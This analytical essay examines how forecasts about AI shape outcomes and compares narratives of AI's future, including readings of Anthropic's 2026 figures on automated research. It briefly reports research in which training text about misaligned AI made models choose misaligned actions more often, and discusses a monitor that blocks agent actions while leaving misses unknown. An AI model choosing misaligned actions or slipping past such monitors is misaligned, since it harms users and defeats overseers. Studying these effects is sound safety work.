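A *self-fulfilling* forecast makes the event it predicts more likely, and a *self-defeating* forecast makes it less likely. The sociologist Robert Merton made the first idea famous in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). His example is a solvent bank that fails because people believe it will fail and rush to withdraw their money. Jonah's warning that Nineveh would be destroyed was self-defeating, because the people repented and the city was spared. A traffic report that predicts a jam can also be self-defeating if it sends drivers down another road.

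It might seem that nobody could make an accurate public forecast if people react to it. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that this is often possible, provided that the forecaster allows for the reaction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI disaster is 40 per cent if nobody says anything, and that governments respond to a published forecast by reducing the risk by half the announced figure:

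actual risk = 40% − ½ × announced risk

If a forecaster announces a 40 per cent risk and the alarm this causes cuts the risk to 20 per cent, her forecast is wrong. If she had announced about 27 per cent, the risk would have fallen to about that level and her forecast would have been right.

When forecasts are self-fulfilling, more than one may be accurate. Suppose depositors stay calm if an expert puts the chance of a bank's failure below 50 per cent, and the real chance is then 5 per cent. If the expert puts it higher, they panic and the real chance is 95 per cent. Forecasts of 5 per cent and 95 per cent would both be correct, so the expert can't choose between them by trying to be accurate. A race to build AI could work in the same way if each government would hold back as long as it expected the others to do so.

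The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group around Nick Land at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, used the word *hyperstitions*, a blend of "hyper" and "superstition", for ideas that make themselves real. A hyperstition can begin as open fiction, whereas Merton's depositors have to believe the rumour. A common example is "cyberspace", a word that the novelist William Gibson invented in the early 1980s and that programmers and investors then used to describe what they were building. The term "hyperstition" makes it sound as if the idea acts on its own. Computer networks would have spread without Gibson, and his fiction could influence them only if people read it, liked it and paid for the cables.

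In *Our Future Is Being Devoured By Feral Thought Experiments*, the political scientist Henry Farrell argues that much writing about AI reverses ordinary determinism, in which a fixed past settles what comes next. The stories he criticises assume that either machines will master people or people will master machines, and they treat the present as important only as a step towards one of these fixed futures. He gives AI 2027 as an example and quotes Land's description of capitalism as "an invasion from the future". Farrell thinks thought experiments are useful for exploring the unknown, but that policymakers have begun to treat one family of them as knowledge, which crowds out the many other futures people might choose.

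Farrell argues persuasively that these stories crowd out other concerns. A minister who asks only which of two endings a policy leads to won't notice that it also makes hospitals worse. But he goes too far when he says that people can't make even hedged predictions about AI. The dated predictions in AI 2027 expected faster progress than occurred, but they were much more accurate than guesswork. Farrell's objection is much stronger against the parts of such stories that describe what society will look like afterwards.

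Stories about AI can also come true in a new way, because developers train models on what people write. Cameron Tice and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI behaving badly or well. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The models were small by current standards and much of the added text was synthetic, so the size of the effect in a leading model is uncertain. The finding is a poor reason to stop publishing warnings, since developers can filter their training data or add examples of AI behaving well.

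### When accuracy and effect pull apart

These effects leave a forecaster with a difficult choice. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a company will automate its research next year. If she publishes that figure, governments may prepare, or investors may put in more money and bring the date closer. She could give a lower number to avoid encouraging a race, or a higher one to get attention.

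The best argument for a forecaster always giving her real estimate is that readers can't use a forecast they suspect she has adjusted. Once they know she exaggerates for good causes, they will discount what she says, and she will have to exaggerate more to have the same effect. In March 2009, after months of small earthquakes in the Italian city of L'Aquila, a senior official tried to calm people by saying the tremors were a favourable sign because they released energy. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives of some of the dead said their families had stayed indoors that night because of what officials had told them.

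Forecasters also seldom know what effect they will have. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027, which warns about a race with China. Two months later the White House published a plan titled *Winning the Race*. The plan might have been even less cautious without the warning, but anyone who had slanted a forecast to influence Vance would have given up accuracy for an effect they couldn't predict. The experiments also suggest that effects are hard to predict, since few people would have guessed that a balanced statement would make readers less likely to sign petitions.

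People who want forecasters to weigh consequences answer that publishing is an act like any other, and that telling the truth can do harm. In September 2007 the BBC correctly reported that the British bank Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Depositors queued the next morning and soon withdrew billions of pounds. Ordinary methods of scoring forecasts also ignore consequences. A common one, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who announces a 40 per cent chance of disaster, and so prompts the action that prevents it, scores 0.16. That is worse than the 0.0025 scored by someone who dismissed the danger at 5 per cent, even though the first forecast was more useful.

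These are good reasons to think about whether, when and how to publish a forecast, but much weaker reasons to change the number. The government ended the run on Northern Rock by guaranteeing deposits, which gave people a true reason to stay calm. A forecaster who discovers that a dangerous method needs surprisingly little computing power could likewise tell regulators and the companies concerned before everyone else. If she publishes a date that assumes nobody slows down, she can put that condition in the headline, where a journalist is less likely to leave it out.

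## Stating novelty and direction separately: the accounts compared

Most readers see a forecast only once it is finished, and have to separate its claims themselves. Two published comparisons of writing about AI list what to look for.

### Valence, effectiveness and trajectory

Meredith Ringel Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, wants to help the public judge what it reads and hears about AI. Morris (2026), in *VET*, describes three features of any text on the subject:

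- *Valence* is how good or bad the writer thinks AI is. It covers AI's effects, but also the writer's attitude to things like capitalism and privacy, and any motives the writer attributes to AI itself.
- *Effectiveness* is how well the writer thinks AI works, including how it compares with people at the same task.
- *Trajectory* is how fast the writer expects change to come. Technical progress, adoption and effects on society can each have a different speed.

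Morris uses these features to sort American discussion of AI into four narratives.

| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | An example she gives | One of her objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Very positive | High | Fast | Andreessen's manifesto | Self-driving cars have spread slowly despite good safety records |
| Doom | Very negative | High | Fast | Yudkowsky and Soares | Readers may reject safe and useful AI |
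| Denial | Very negative | Low | Slow | *The AI Con*, by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna | AI already helps programmers and doctors |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow | Narayanan and Kapoor | People may think they have longer to prepare than they do |

The framework is useful because it separates people who would otherwise look like allies. Yudkowsky and Bender are both very negative about AI, but he fears that it will become too capable, while she thinks it works badly. A big improvement in AI models would strengthen his case and weaken hers.

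Morris thinks denial narratives contradict themselves, since they often combine the claim that AI is ineffective with the warning that people will adopt it too quickly. But the two are compatible, because people can adopt a tool that works badly. The Australian government used its Robodebt software on hundreds of thousands of people even though it was bad at finding debts.

Morris's case against normalcy is also weaker than it looks. She cites an Anthropic model that found many serious security flaws, new mathematical results and companies that use AI to build better AI. These are all examples of technical progress, while Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is that adoption and social effects will be slow. By her own distinction, fast technical progress doesn't refute a forecast about adoption or social effects. She also cites layoffs at software companies and slower hiring of junior programmers,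 which are more relevant but come from the industry closest to AI.

Morris chose well-known examples, nearly all from American debates, rather than sampling texts, and she presents the result as her own opinion. Her categories fit texts better than people, because Amodei wrote one of her examples of hype and also signed the 2023 statement on extinction that she discusses under doom. Valence is a single scale from bad to good, so it can't represent a change that helps shareholders and hurts clerks. She also has no separate category for novelty. A fast trajectory isn't the same as an unprecedented change, since smartphones spread very quickly but earlier history was still a useful guide.

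### Reading three manifestos

Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev, whose *The Stories We Govern By* finds determinism in three very different texts, ask questions that come closer to separating novelty, direction and steering. They chose one manifesto-style text for each of three groups: *The Problem*, by Yudkowsky's institute, for people who fear extinction; Andreessen's manifesto for accelerationists; and the DAIR Institute's research philosophy for critics of present harm. They then compared the texts along four dimensions:

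- *The future.* Yudkowsky's institute puts survival first, Andreessen wants abundance, and DAIR wants technology that serves marginalised communities.
- *Social order and values.* The institute thinks everyone loses if a superintelligence has the wrong aims. Andreessen admires people who build things and treats regulators as obstacles. DAIR wants communities to help choose research questions and to receive pay for taking part.
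- *Science and technology.* The institute expects AI to take science out of human hands, which would be a sharp break with the past. Andreessen sees a new frontier in a long history of progress. DAIR regards technology as political and considers refusing to build something a legitimate choice.
- *Determinism or agency.* The institute looks to international agreement, Andreessen to entrepreneurs, and DAIR to grassroots organising.

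Three texts are a very small sample, and Oldenburg and Papyshev call their results a snapshot. They also say they can't explain how such ideas reach policymakers. Manifestos are especially likely to express certainty and present stark choices, so the sample probably makes each group look more rigid than it is. DAIR's text is mainly about how to do research, so it is a poor guide to what critics focused on present harms expect AI to do. The sample includes no defense of the view that AI is normal technology.

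As an alternative to all three, Oldenburg and Papyshev want governments to test policies in small pilots, record the harms and benefits that follow, and give injured people a way to complain and get redress. This would have helped Robodebt's victims. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge the objection that some catastrophes leave no chance to learn, and reply that nuclear regulators improved safety after accidents such as Three Mile Island. But they concede that the comparison may not hold, because people survived those accidents.

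### Five accounts side by side

The table compares the main accounts of transformative AI. Each column simplifies a family of views whose proponents disagree. Few of them say what would change their minds, so the last row suggests evidence that reasonably should.

| | Techno-optimist | Accelerationist | Cautionary | Present harms | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Past progress, much faster | The next stage of capitalism or evolution; for Land, a future without humans | An opponent or a tool of power with no precedent | Old injustices with new tools | Comparable to electricity |
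| Direction | Better for nearly everyone | Good, though Land doesn't mean good for people | Ruin or tyranny is a serious risk | Worse for people with little power | Mixed, and dependent on use |
| Standard of value | Health, wealth and choice | Growth of intelligence or energy use; on the left, free time | Survival and human control | Justice for those affected | Ordinary human welfare |
| Who steers | Builders and markets, or institutions in modest versions | Nobody, markets or the public, depending on the version | Companies and governments, while they still can | Companies and public agencies | Many institutions, over decades |
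| Remedy | Build, and remove what blocks the benefits | Speed up, or speed up defence | Research, slowdown or a ban | Rights, liability and refusal | Regulation and resilience |
| What should change the view | Years of faster AI research without better health or incomes | Lasting limits on a profitable AI system that leave people better off | Safety methods that keep working as systems become more capable | Long use of such systems with few errors and effective appeals | A sudden jump in output or job losses across many industries |

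Some of these disagreements are about facts. A cautionary writer and a defender of the normal-technology view both want people to survive and prosper, so evidence about how fast AI spreads, and whether people can correct it, could lead them to agree. Yudkowsky and Land both expect a more intelligent successor to replace humanity if development continues, but they disagree about whether that is bad. No discovery about AI's abilities would settle that question, so anyone who wants to persuade Land has to argue about value.

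### One set of figures, five readings

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

The best-known figure is that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no person involved). As Mint explains, AI "collaborates" at AL3, where it can do large parts of a task under close human direction. It "leads" at AL4, where it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. In ordinary English, the leader of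 a project usually helps to choose its aims, so readers who see only the word "leads" may imagine more independence than Anthropic measured.

Anthropic measured the automation of its own AI research and development largely with its own models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its finest level. It used Claude to analyze how staff carried out the tasks and a separate Claude model to rate the degree of automation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge AI's work. If the rating model overstated automation in both months, the reported rise is more reliable than the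 reported level.

The share of work Claude does is also different from how much it speeds up the company. Suppose, generously, that the 26 per cent would otherwise take 26 per cent of the staff's time, that Claude does it instantly, and that everything else takes as long as before. The whole job would then take 74 per cent of the time, making the company about 1.35 times as fast. To double its speed, the company would also need people to do the remaining work about 1.5 times as fast.

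Anthropic also reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later found roughly a twofold speed-up, but that headline estimate covers acceleration from every cause. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised it to 1.8 times the old rate, which is close enough to a doubling for reasonable people to disagree about whether it counts as one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

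METR's own estimate is very imprecise. Infobae reports that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The index mostly measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4.

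Self-reported gains are much higher. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Earlier in the year, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had questioned a claim that an older model made staff four times as productive, and guessed that it had sped up their labour by a factor of about 1.55.

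The figures suggest that Anthropic is improving its models faster. A techno-optimist can read this as good news for patients, since better models may find drugs sooner. But the figures don't cover medicine, and they don't show that hospitals or patients will receive the benefits twice as fast as before.

An *accelerationist* will see a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI. METR's findings support that too, although staff told its researchers that AI mostly assists people and seldom contributes on its own. Land's further claim that nobody steers the loop is unsupported. Managers at Anthropic decide how much computing power to allocate to each kind of work, and the company says it would expect its figures to change if AI developers agreed to slow down.

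Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a cautionary reading, in which a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He thinks such a rapid change would probably kill everyone, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that companies could stop. METR's report gives the short timeline some support. Its researchers found no major bottleneck to further progress in the next 12 months, but their view of the bottlenecks changed several times and they weren't confident in it.

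The 26 per cent figure by itself is a poor basis for extrapolation. If we treat February's figure as exactly 1 per cent, growth of 25 points every six months would bring the share to 51 per cent in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve that levels off at 100 per cent would bring it to about 92 per cent. Two measurements can't show which curve is right, or whether the share will level off at 40 per cent. They also can't show that a company with fully automated research would cause a disaster, and that part of Mowshowitz's reading depends on the arguments about alignment.

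The oversight figures have a similar gap. Anthropic says that an automated monitor checks every action its research agents take, and that in August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. These figures don't show how many harmful actions the monitor missed, so whether readers find them alarming or reassuring may depend on how cautious they already are.

*Critics of present harm* can rightly point out that a company preparing to sell shares chose what to measure and what to publish, and that the figures leave out the people its products affect. About 6 per cent of the computing power for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July, and the public had no say in that share. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions in METR's report made it harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is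 Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. But it would be a mistake to dismiss the figures as advertising, because outside researchers who saw the private evidence also found a considerable speed-up.

Defenders of the *normal-technology* view can say that people still set the tasks and supervise them, as engineers do with other software. Experts disagreed about this even before the new figures appeared. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says some participants saw a possible major strategic surprise and others saw a mundane extension of existing tools. The absence of any AL5 work fits the mundane reading. The jump from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months fits it less well, although it happened inside the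 company that makes the tool.

### How to frame a forecast better

Several habits would make these disagreements easier to see, though each has a cost.

The most useful approach is to give separate probabilities for whether AI will be able to do something by a given date, how much society will change if it can, and whether that change will be good. A single "30 per cent chance of catastrophe" could come from someone who is sure that AI will arrive and is fairly hopeful about it, or from someone who doubts that it will arrive but expects the worst if it does. These two people should prepare for quite different things. The objection is that three invented numbers look more scientific than one. Forecasters can help by giving ranges and admitting which numbers are guesses. They should also make the later probabilities conditional on the earlier ones, because an AI strong enough to transform the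 economy may be more dangerous than a weaker one.

Forecasters should also state the conditions for a good or bad result, such as whether companies can check an AI's aims before they deploy it. Two or three specific conditions are usually enough, because a long list gives the forecaster an excuse for any result. Readers can check a condition like "unless the United States and China agree to limit training runs by 2028", whereas "unless people act wisely" is too vague to be useful.

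*Naming who gains and who loses* is harder. Forecasters often know much less about distribution than about technology, and a confident guess about which workers will suffer may send students away from good careers. When forecasters don't know who will gain or lose, they can name the decision that will determine the outcome. For a new drug, that might be whether the patent holder lets factories in poor countries make cheap copies.

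Few writers object in principle to including mixed outcomes, but "mixed" can cover everything between paradise and extinction. It could describe cheap medicine with higher unemployment, or an attack that killed a million people before governments recovered. A forecaster should describe at least one such future in enough detail for readers to judge it. Anthropic did a little of this in June 2026, when it described three possible futures: the trend stalls, AI makes companies far more productive while people keep directing it, or AI improves itself fully. In the second, a company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000, but The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that this future also had dangers, including authoritarian surveillance.

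*Avoiding inevitability* mostly means saying who would have to do what. Karnofsky's *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny* (2021) compares the world to a ship. Rowing means trying to reach the present destination faster, and steering means trying to reach a better one. Anchoring means holding the ship in place, equity means treating the people aboard more fairly, and mutiny means challenging the way the whole voyage works. Effective accelerationists mainly want to row. Cautionary writers want to steer or anchor, and critics of present harm are more interested in equity and sometimes mutiny. A forecast that gives only the date when AI will arrive describes how fast the ship is moving but not where it is going.

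The image has limits, because the people aboard disagree about where to go, and steering can make things worse when nobody can see far ahead. A more general objection is that some changes are close to certain, and pretending otherwise would be misleading. Sea levels, for example, will keep rising for decades whatever governments do this year. A forecaster who thinks an AI development is nearly certain can give it a 97 per cent chance and then say what people can still influence, as coastal planners do when they decide where to build.

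Finally, forecasters should *say what would prove them wrong*. A forecaster could choose a test she knows she will pass, so it is better to let a critic suggest one. Even people who forecast ruin can commit to predictions about earlier signs. Someone who expects training to produce deceptive systems, for example, can say what fraction of tested models should show deception by 2028 and how far she would lower her estimate if almost none did.

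Following all these rules would make forecasts longer, duller and harder to act on. Karnofsky thought some hesitation was appropriate. In *Call to Vigilance* (2021), the last post in a series arguing that this could be the most important century, he described a mixture of urgency and confusion rather than the excitement or fear that people usually expect from such a claim. He asked readers to stay alert and put themselves in a position to help when they could see what would be useful, rather than rush into whatever action came to mind.

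Vigilance suits a forecast of a very large change whose direction is unknown. It was easier to recommend in 2021, when Karnofsky thought transformative AI was about as likely as not by 2060. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's dates may have only a year, and waiting that long for clarity effectively leaves the decision to others. Vigilance still allows early action that makes sense under several accounts, such as giving outside evaluators access to AI companies.

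### A forecast rewritten

Take an invented forecast that breaks most of these rules: *By 2030, AI will inevitably take over the world's laboratories and usher in an age of cures.* It treats an ability as certain, gives no condition, and moves from laboratories to patients without argument. A more careful version might read:

*If governments do not agree to a long pause, there is a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2030 AI will be able to do most of the work that drug researchers did in 2025. If it can, there is an even chance that regulators will approve at least twice as many new medicines a year by 2040. Patients in rich countries would probably benefit first, and junior researchers could lose their jobs. Poorer patients would benefit much less if patents kept prices high. The forecast of AI's ability will look badly mistaken if AI still cannot plan and interpret routine experiments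 without help in 2030.*

The new version still leaves open whether the change would be good overall. Two forecasters, Ana and Ben, could both accept all of it and add different estimates of the outcome. All the numbers here are illustrative.

| Claim | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do most drug research by the end of 2030, without a long pause | 60% | 60% |
| If so, approvals at least double by 2040 | 50% | 50% |
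| If so, people in both rich and poor countries are clearly better off by 2040 | 60% | 25% |
| If so, the outcome is mixed, with large gains for some and large losses for others | 35% | 50% |
| If so, humanity is extinct or has permanently lost control | 5% | 25% |

The last three rows add up to 100 per cent for each forecaster. After accounting for the chance that AI doesn't arrive in time, Ana puts the chance of ruin by this route at 3 per cent and Ben puts it at 15 per cent. They agree about how powerful AI will be, though a newspaper might call her an optimist and him a doomer, and readers might then assume that they disagree about this. If AI masters drug research in 2029, that won't settle which of them is right.

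Ana and Ben might disagree about ruin only because they disagree about whether engineers will be able to reliably check the aims of such AI. Suppose both believe that, once it exists, the chance of ruin is 1 per cent if engineers can do this and 41 per cent if they can't. Ana's figure of 5 per cent follows if she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that they can, and Ben's figure of 25 per cent follows if he puts that chance at 40 per cent. They could then examine how well the checking methods work instead of arguing about optimism.
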